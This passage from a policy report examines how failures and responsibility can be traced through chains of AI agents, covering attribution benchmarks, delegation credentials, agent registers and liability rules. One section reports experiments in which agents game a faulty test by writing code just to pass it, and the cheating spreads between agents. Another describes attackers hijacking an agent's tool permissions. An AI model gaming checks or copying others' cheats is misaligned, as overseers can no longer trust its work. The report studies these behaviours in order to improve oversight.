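Fuller records make failures easier to trace. When Chen and colleagues gave their software complete records, it identified the right agent in 65.9 per cent of their 220 failures and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the information about the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. The Who&When dataset contains only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of its failures from outputs alone. A company that keeps its agents' outputs but discards their inputs therefore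 loses much of the evidence.

Some newer scores are much higher but harder to interpret. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, and its makers know the culprit in each because they inserted an error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). On a sample of these, Deng and colleagues' program found the right step 80.3 per cent of the time. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in two of the systems, a simple classifier could pick out 95 to 100 per cent of the faulty steps from the reasoning at each step. It never compared a step with the rest of the log, so it must have relied on telltale features of the text. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66 per cent of inserted errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones. The natural failures in Who&When are therefore a better guide to what an investigator would face.

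Tracing can be more useful across many cases than in a single one. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues' three methods all correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual logs. A regulator with thousands of loan files might find that a vendor's income checks caused the most errors, yet be unable to tell what went wrong for a particular applicant.

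### When the cause is not in the last agent

A failure in a multi-agent system may not be the fault of any one agent. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 logs from seven agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The systems failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of tasks, but those rates are out of date because the systems used models from 2024 and 2025.

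The categories are still useful because many of the failures came from the design of the system. If a developer gives an agent an ambiguous role and the agent follows it, a log will show the agent making the mistake, but the developer caused it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. The Cork refusal could be such a case. Perhaps the broker promised to supply only the wages in its database, the vendor promised only to report what its sources returned, and the bank told its orchestrator to refuse anyone below €2,000. Each agent might then have done its job, though nobody had made sure the wage figure covered all her employers.

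Fault can also depend on who was supposed to catch a mistake. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the vendor's agent probably made the decisive error in the Cork case, because a correct income figure would have led to a different decision. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a later agent if it had the explicit job of checking for such mistakes, because the system could still have recovered until that agent missed the problem. Under their rule, if the bank had told its orchestrator to verify incomes, the fault would move from the vendor's agent to the bank's. Both definitions are reasonable, but an investigator has to choose one before using software to identify the agent at fault.

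Misconduct can also spread from one agent to another. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. One of the tests that checked their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit honest code anyway, report the faulty test, or break its instructions and cheat by writing code just to pass it. In one experiment with agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

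Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Vaid did not label any work in these networks as accepted, so exposure to cheating was enough on its own to spread it.

An investigator could easily miss the connection between an agent's cheating and the teammate's cheat it had seen. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so no copied text led back to the teammate. A record of what the agent had read would reveal much more than its output. Catching the original cheat doesn't necessarily end its influence either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated.

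Sometimes an agent's act can be traced to whoever wrote its instructions. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. When agents in teams had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. A manager could tell agents the same thing without intending to encourage cheating.

These results may not apply to every agent or every kind of work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing an accepted cheat. Still, a firm that tests a supplier's agent in isolation could miss behaviour that appears only when the agent reads other agents' work.

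### What outsiders can see of deployed agents

Researchers in these experiments had the logs, but a shop or government office that receives a request from an agent usually has only the request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

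Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify which product had sent them. The signature doesn't identify the customer who gave the instruction.

The agents' own users often can't see much more. Ten of the 30 products provided detailed traces of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six summarized the reasoning without detailed records of tool use. For many business products, it was unclear whether a customer could monitor individual runs. The Index also describes how responsibility is split when a business builds an agent on a platform such as HubSpot's. The platform's provider can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect the underlying model.

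The Index covers what developers disclose, and a product may have undocumented features. Developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The findings are also nearly a year old, so some of these products have probably changed.

Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports more recent data from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. The data show that 97.7 per cent of the agent sessions Arkose classed as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. The figure depends on Arkose's own classification, and the company benefits if businesses worry about unidentified agents, but the result is broadly consistent with the Index.

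Stojan also cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note that combines several vendor-sponsored surveys. It reports that 43 per cent of organisations use shared accounts for agents, 31 per cent let agents operate under a human user's identity, and 68 per cent can't reliably tell agents from humans in their logs. The alliance describes the note as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

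A shared account doesn't show an investigator who acted, but a borrowed login can point to the wrong person, who would be better off if the record identified no one.

### From the faulty agent to the accountable person

Suppose an investigator establishes that the vendor's agent mistook one wage for the applicant's whole income. To trace the error from that software to a person, she needs to know who wrote the agent's instructions, who approved the version that ran that day, and who at the bank accepted the vendor's service. The answers are in contracts, approval forms and staff records. None of the tests described here measures whether anyone can find those documents or connect them to the right log entry.

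A regulator can also find an accountable person without finding the faulty agent. In the UK, it can identify the head of lending from her statement of responsibilities, without checking any logs. The trace matters when the regulator asks what she should have done differently. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, even a perfect trace wouldn't lead to a named individual.

A firm may be liable even if nobody finds out where the fault occurred, because the law often assigns the duty to whoever holds a certain role. The bank remains the controller whichever agent made the mistake. If the applicant shows that a breach of the GDPR harmed her, a company involved in the processing can escape liability under Article 82 only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A missing log could therefore hurt the company more than her. Similarly, someone injured by a defective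 product doesn't have to identify the engineer who made the mistake.

The missing trace still matters to the firms, because without it the bank may be unable to recover its costs from the vendor or the broker. The bank may also be unable to fix the problem, and will then keep refusing people who have two jobs.

The effect of a missing record on an individual depends on who has to prove what. A UK regulator must show that a Senior Manager failed to take reasonable steps, so gaps in the logs might protect her, although allowing those gaps could itself count as the failure. A missing log would instead hurt the factory operator, because the altered figure would remain under his name.

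## Proposals for keeping a named person attached to an agent's acts

The factory operator would be safer if the record showed that an agent had changed his figure, and on whose authority. Some proposals would make agents carry that information from one company to the next. Others would have firms or public registers supply the person's name, or would change who pays when nobody can identify that person.

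### From a person's identity to an agent's permission

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on the systems that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. In these systems the user doesn't hand over a password. The service receives a token, a signed piece of data that it can check. South and colleagues add tokens for agents. With a fee ceiling of €5,000, the freight booking would work like this:

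1. The logistics manager logs in to an identity provider, which could be her employer. It issues a token that identifies her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent receives its own identity token, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It permits the agent to book cargo space for up to €5,000 and expires on Friday.
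4. The agent presents the tokens to the broker, whose system checks the signatures and refuses any request outside the limits.

Agents often log in as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that contain both the user's identity and the agent's, so that the record shows both from the first step. An auditor could then distinguish a laboratory analyst's own entries from those her agent made.

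The tokens could also settle some contract disputes. Under agency law, a firm may have to honour a deal that its agent only appeared to have authority to make. South and colleagues argue that a token lets the other side check the agent's authority instead of relying on appearances.

Anyone who receives a delegation token can identify the person who signed it, provided the provider has checked her identity properly. The token shows much less about her control over the agent. Unlike someone who signs a drug record under FDA's rules, she signs before she knows what the agent will do. She may also be the wrong person to hold accountable. In the Cork case, nobody at the bank started the income check, so the token would name whoever gave the orchestrator its standing permission, perhaps an engineer rather than the head of lending.

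The limits have to be precise enough for software to enforce. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the user's plain instructions into formal rules, which the user then approves. They concede that the user may miss a mistake in the rules, and that an attacker could trick the model into writing rules that allow too much.

Even a valid token can implicate an innocent person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent. The attacker uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the agent's identity is genuine.

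### Giving a sub-agent less than the agent received

In an example from South and colleagues, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes what its user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of that authorisation in a fixed format, such as permission to read only the amounts and vendor names in one dataset. Either the user or the project management agent then approves it. If the project management agent does so, the handoff is better recorded, but no human has checked it.

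Other schemes use cryptography to enforce the narrowing of permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one that uses macaroons, which are tokens that let any holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them. The manager's agent could pass the broker's agent a permission limited to one route and €4,800, and the broker's agent could not raise the amount. Another scheme, VERA, lets someone cancel a single link in a delegation chain. If the manager withdrew her permission, the broker's agent could no longer book for her but could still work for its other customers.

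Spending limits set separately for each agent can still add up to too much. If the orchestrator gave three brokers' agents a ceiling of €5,000 each, they could spend €15,000 between them. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each amount against an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. Its protocol also checks an agent's authority against the same company record that governs human delegates, so a firm would not need two lists of who may approve what.

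Companies need a common format for their agents to exchange these permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry guidelines both treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a gap that blocks business use. In February, NIST set out its plans in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed linking agents to specific users and the agents' actions to a human authorisation. The first effort covers only agents within an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so the handoff from the broker to an unfamiliar carrier would have to wait.

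In a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) said the paper had received more than 600 formal responses and discussed plans for a demonstration. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), still contains a request for comments and describes the demonstration as undecided. South and colleagues give example uses but no trial results, so nobody yet knows how often a credential would remain intact after passing through a chain of real companies.

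Their main objections to their own scheme are inconvenience and loss of privacy. A user might have to authorise her agent separately with every service, much as she logs in to each account when setting up an email program. The identity provider could also track which services her agent visits. A different kind of credential would let her disclose only what a service needs, for example that an authorised employee has approved €5,000. The broker would then not learn her name, and an injured outsider would need the user's employer or a court to reveal it. That seems a reasonable compromise if the employer has to keep the name on file.

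### Registering agents

*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each running instance of a system, such as one chat session. Those who deal with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, much as the police can use a number plate to look up a car's keeper, though not who was driving.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A register would link every agent to one or more identified legal persons. Each agent would also have a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can evaluate while the agent is running. The carrier's entry might name the company and allow its agent to commit port slots only up to a customer's stated limit. Before each booking, the software would check the request against that instrument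 and the applicable law. The responsible person could also revoke the agent's authority through a "legal kill switch".

A public register would mainly help an outsider find the responsible firm. It might not identify a human, because a company is also a legal person. The kill switch gives somebody real control over what the agent does next, but not over what it has already done, such as booking the port slot in the freight example.

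Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. An unregistered agent may be cheaper to run, and a shop that turns it away may lose the sale to a competitor. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. The joint cybersecurity guidance similarly recommends that systems deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from a trusted registry. This is practical within one firm, but between firms it would probably need legislation. Even then, an agent run from abroad could pose as an ordinary browser. AULA is untested, and the AULA paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

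Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that each organisation give every agent a unique identity and manage these identities centrally. Each identity should be linked to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". An investigator might therefore trace a sub-agent to its orchestrator, and the orchestrator to a department, without reaching a person.

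### A named owner for each decision

Companies can close that gap with a decision-rights register, a simpler document that lists which decisions each AI system may make, who reviews and approves its outputs, and how the firm documents them. Coney, in *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, points out that a policy can repeatedly require human oversight without specifying who the human is or what she should check.

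For the bank, one entry might cover refusals for low income and name the head of lending as owner. Another could name whoever decides which outside companies the orchestrator may consult. The second entry matters more in a delegation chain, because the bank can't list every decision that an outside company's agent will make. The register would name a person where Article 22 does not, and a spreadsheet could be enough to keep it. Customers would not see it unless the bank published it.

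A firm could misuse such a register to prepare a scapegoat. If it names a junior analyst as owner of the loan agent, everyone above her can cite the register to blame her. The best protection is to list only people who can change the agent's limits or switch it off, and to record that they accepted the role. An owner could still be blamed for a fault that nobody told her about, so she also needs access to complaints and error reports.

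IMDA's framework describes a comparable arrangement at PwC Singapore for a system that drafts reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A technical team maintains and monitors the system, and users must review and approve each draft before using it. The description includes no figures on whether reviewers catch more mistakes as a result.

### Limits on delegation and fixed approvals

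Another way to keep a person attached is to limit how agents pass on authority. IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions be non-transferable by default and no wider than those of the human who grants them. The joint guidance would bar agents from changing their own privileges, or from starting an unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Under either rule, the sub-agent at the drug factory could not have silently inherited the right to edit production records.

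These limits make chains slower and less flexible, and current technology doesn't always support them. IMDA acknowledges that identity systems have difficulty when agents create sub-agents. According to a case study in the framework, the drug company MSD uses a blunter method: by default, it confines agents bundled with a vendor's software to that vendor's platform. This keeps handoffs between platforms rare, but it also prevents work that needs two platforms.

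A firm may want a human to approve every act of certain kinds. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, which always pauses the work at a set step, from escalation, in which the agent decides when to ask for help. Escalation saves time but depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong. The sub-agent that changed 31 hours to 13 had a plausible reason to think it was correcting a typo, so it might never have asked. The joint guidance recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a human must approve an act.

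Safin and Balta also describe "write staging", in which an agent saves a change as a pending entry that a person can amend before it becomes final. The quality reviewer would then have seen both figures before she signed. Of all these remedies, write staging most improves her ability to affect the decision. Safin and Balta's two worked examples from the public sector show how their tactics fit together, but not how well reviewers would perform.

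IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and refusing them by default if no supervisor can be reached. It also asks firms to measure how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who never overrules an agent may be inattentive or may have a very good agent, and planting a few known mistakes would show which. NIST's *Back to the Future* adds that approval fatigue undermines the accountability approvals are meant to provide.

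Singapore has collected some early experience. It published version 1.5 of the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). One of the case studies covers Dayos, an automation company that replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos sorted the tickets by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic:

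| Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, accounting updates | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Humans only |

The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study doesn't report how many mistakes the agent made or how often engineers rejected its proposals, so it is evidence that the arrangement is affordable but not that it works as a safeguard. Internal IT tickets are also an easy test. The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude deciding who gets a loan.

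### Changing who has to pay

Lawmakers could change the rules on liability rather than the technology. Under strict liability, the firm that deploys an agent would pay for the harm it causes, even if the firm had taken every sensible precaution. For example, if a company's agents make 100,000 bookings a year and, despite good controls, one in 10,000 goes wrong and costs a stranger €50,000, the losses total €500,000 a year, or €5 per booking. Strict liability would shift this cost to the company from the strangers, who would bear it under ordinary negligence law. The company would then have a reason to stop using agents for any booking where they save less than €5.

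Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether deployers should face strict liability. They object that the scale of the risk would discourage firms from using agents unless there is infrastructure for managing and insuring it. Insurers need data on past losses, and they have little for agents. But the losses occur whether or not liability is strict, and the deployer is better placed than an injured stranger to reduce or insure them. A legislature could cap damages at first and raise the cap as insurers gain experience. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that strict liability doesn't produce the evidence needed to identify which firm deployed the agent.

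Joint liability along the chain would make this easier, because the injured person would need to find only one responsible firm. The GDPR and EU product liability law already impose it for the harms they cover, and a wider rule could extend it to losses such as the freight overspend. It could be harsh on a small data broker that had to pay for a large loss after supplying one wrong figure, and cautious firms might stop buying from small suppliers. The broker could partly protect itself by keeping signed records of what the others asked for, so joint liability would give firms a financial reason to adopt the credentials described above.

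Neither rule names a human being. A law could do so by requiring every large firm to appoint a senior manager for AI, on the model of the UK's existing regime. A regulator would then always know whom to contact. But one executive can't run lending, payments and recruitment just because all three use agents, and the head of lending might assume that the AI manager had tested the income check. The AI manager would be blamed for decisions they didn't control. Giving them a veto over new agents would answer part of this objection. A better division might leave each business decision with the executive who already runs that business, and make the AI manager responsible for shared controls such as the register and the credentials. The UK regime has no such role, so the idea is untested there.

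### Whether responsibility can always be assigned

Formal work suggests that no set of records will identify a blameworthy individual in every case. One problem comes from the way groups combine judgements. Suppose two employees and an agent assess a loan application at the bank, which lends only if the applicant has enough income, a verified identity and manageable debts. The software takes a majority vote on each question:

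| Assessor | Enough income? | Identity verified? | Manageable debts? | Would lend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second employee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | The bank lends |

All three assessors would have refused the loan, but the bank grants it under its voting rule. If the borrower can't repay, each assessor can truthfully say that the decision went against their judgement. The philosopher Philip Pettit used a similar example in 2007 to argue that people should hold groups responsible as well as their members. The result assumes that the assessors vote honestly and that none of them has a veto, which would have let any one of them stop the loan. Someone chose the voting rule, and a decision-rights register could name that person.

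The theorem by Tibebu and Shemtaga covers highly autonomous agents in a loop with humans. In these cases, the participants together may not have foreseen enough of the risk to bear all the blame. Narrower permissions reduce an agent's autonomy, but a reviewer who sends work back to the agent creates the kind of loop the theorem covers.

Naming an owner in advance is consistent with the theorem because it gives up one of the theorem's conditions, that nobody should bear more responsibility than they could foresee. This is somewhat unfair to the owner, but the law can limit the unfairness by separating compensation from penalties. The firm compensates the injured person in full, and the owner faces a penalty only if she failed to take reasonable steps within her power.
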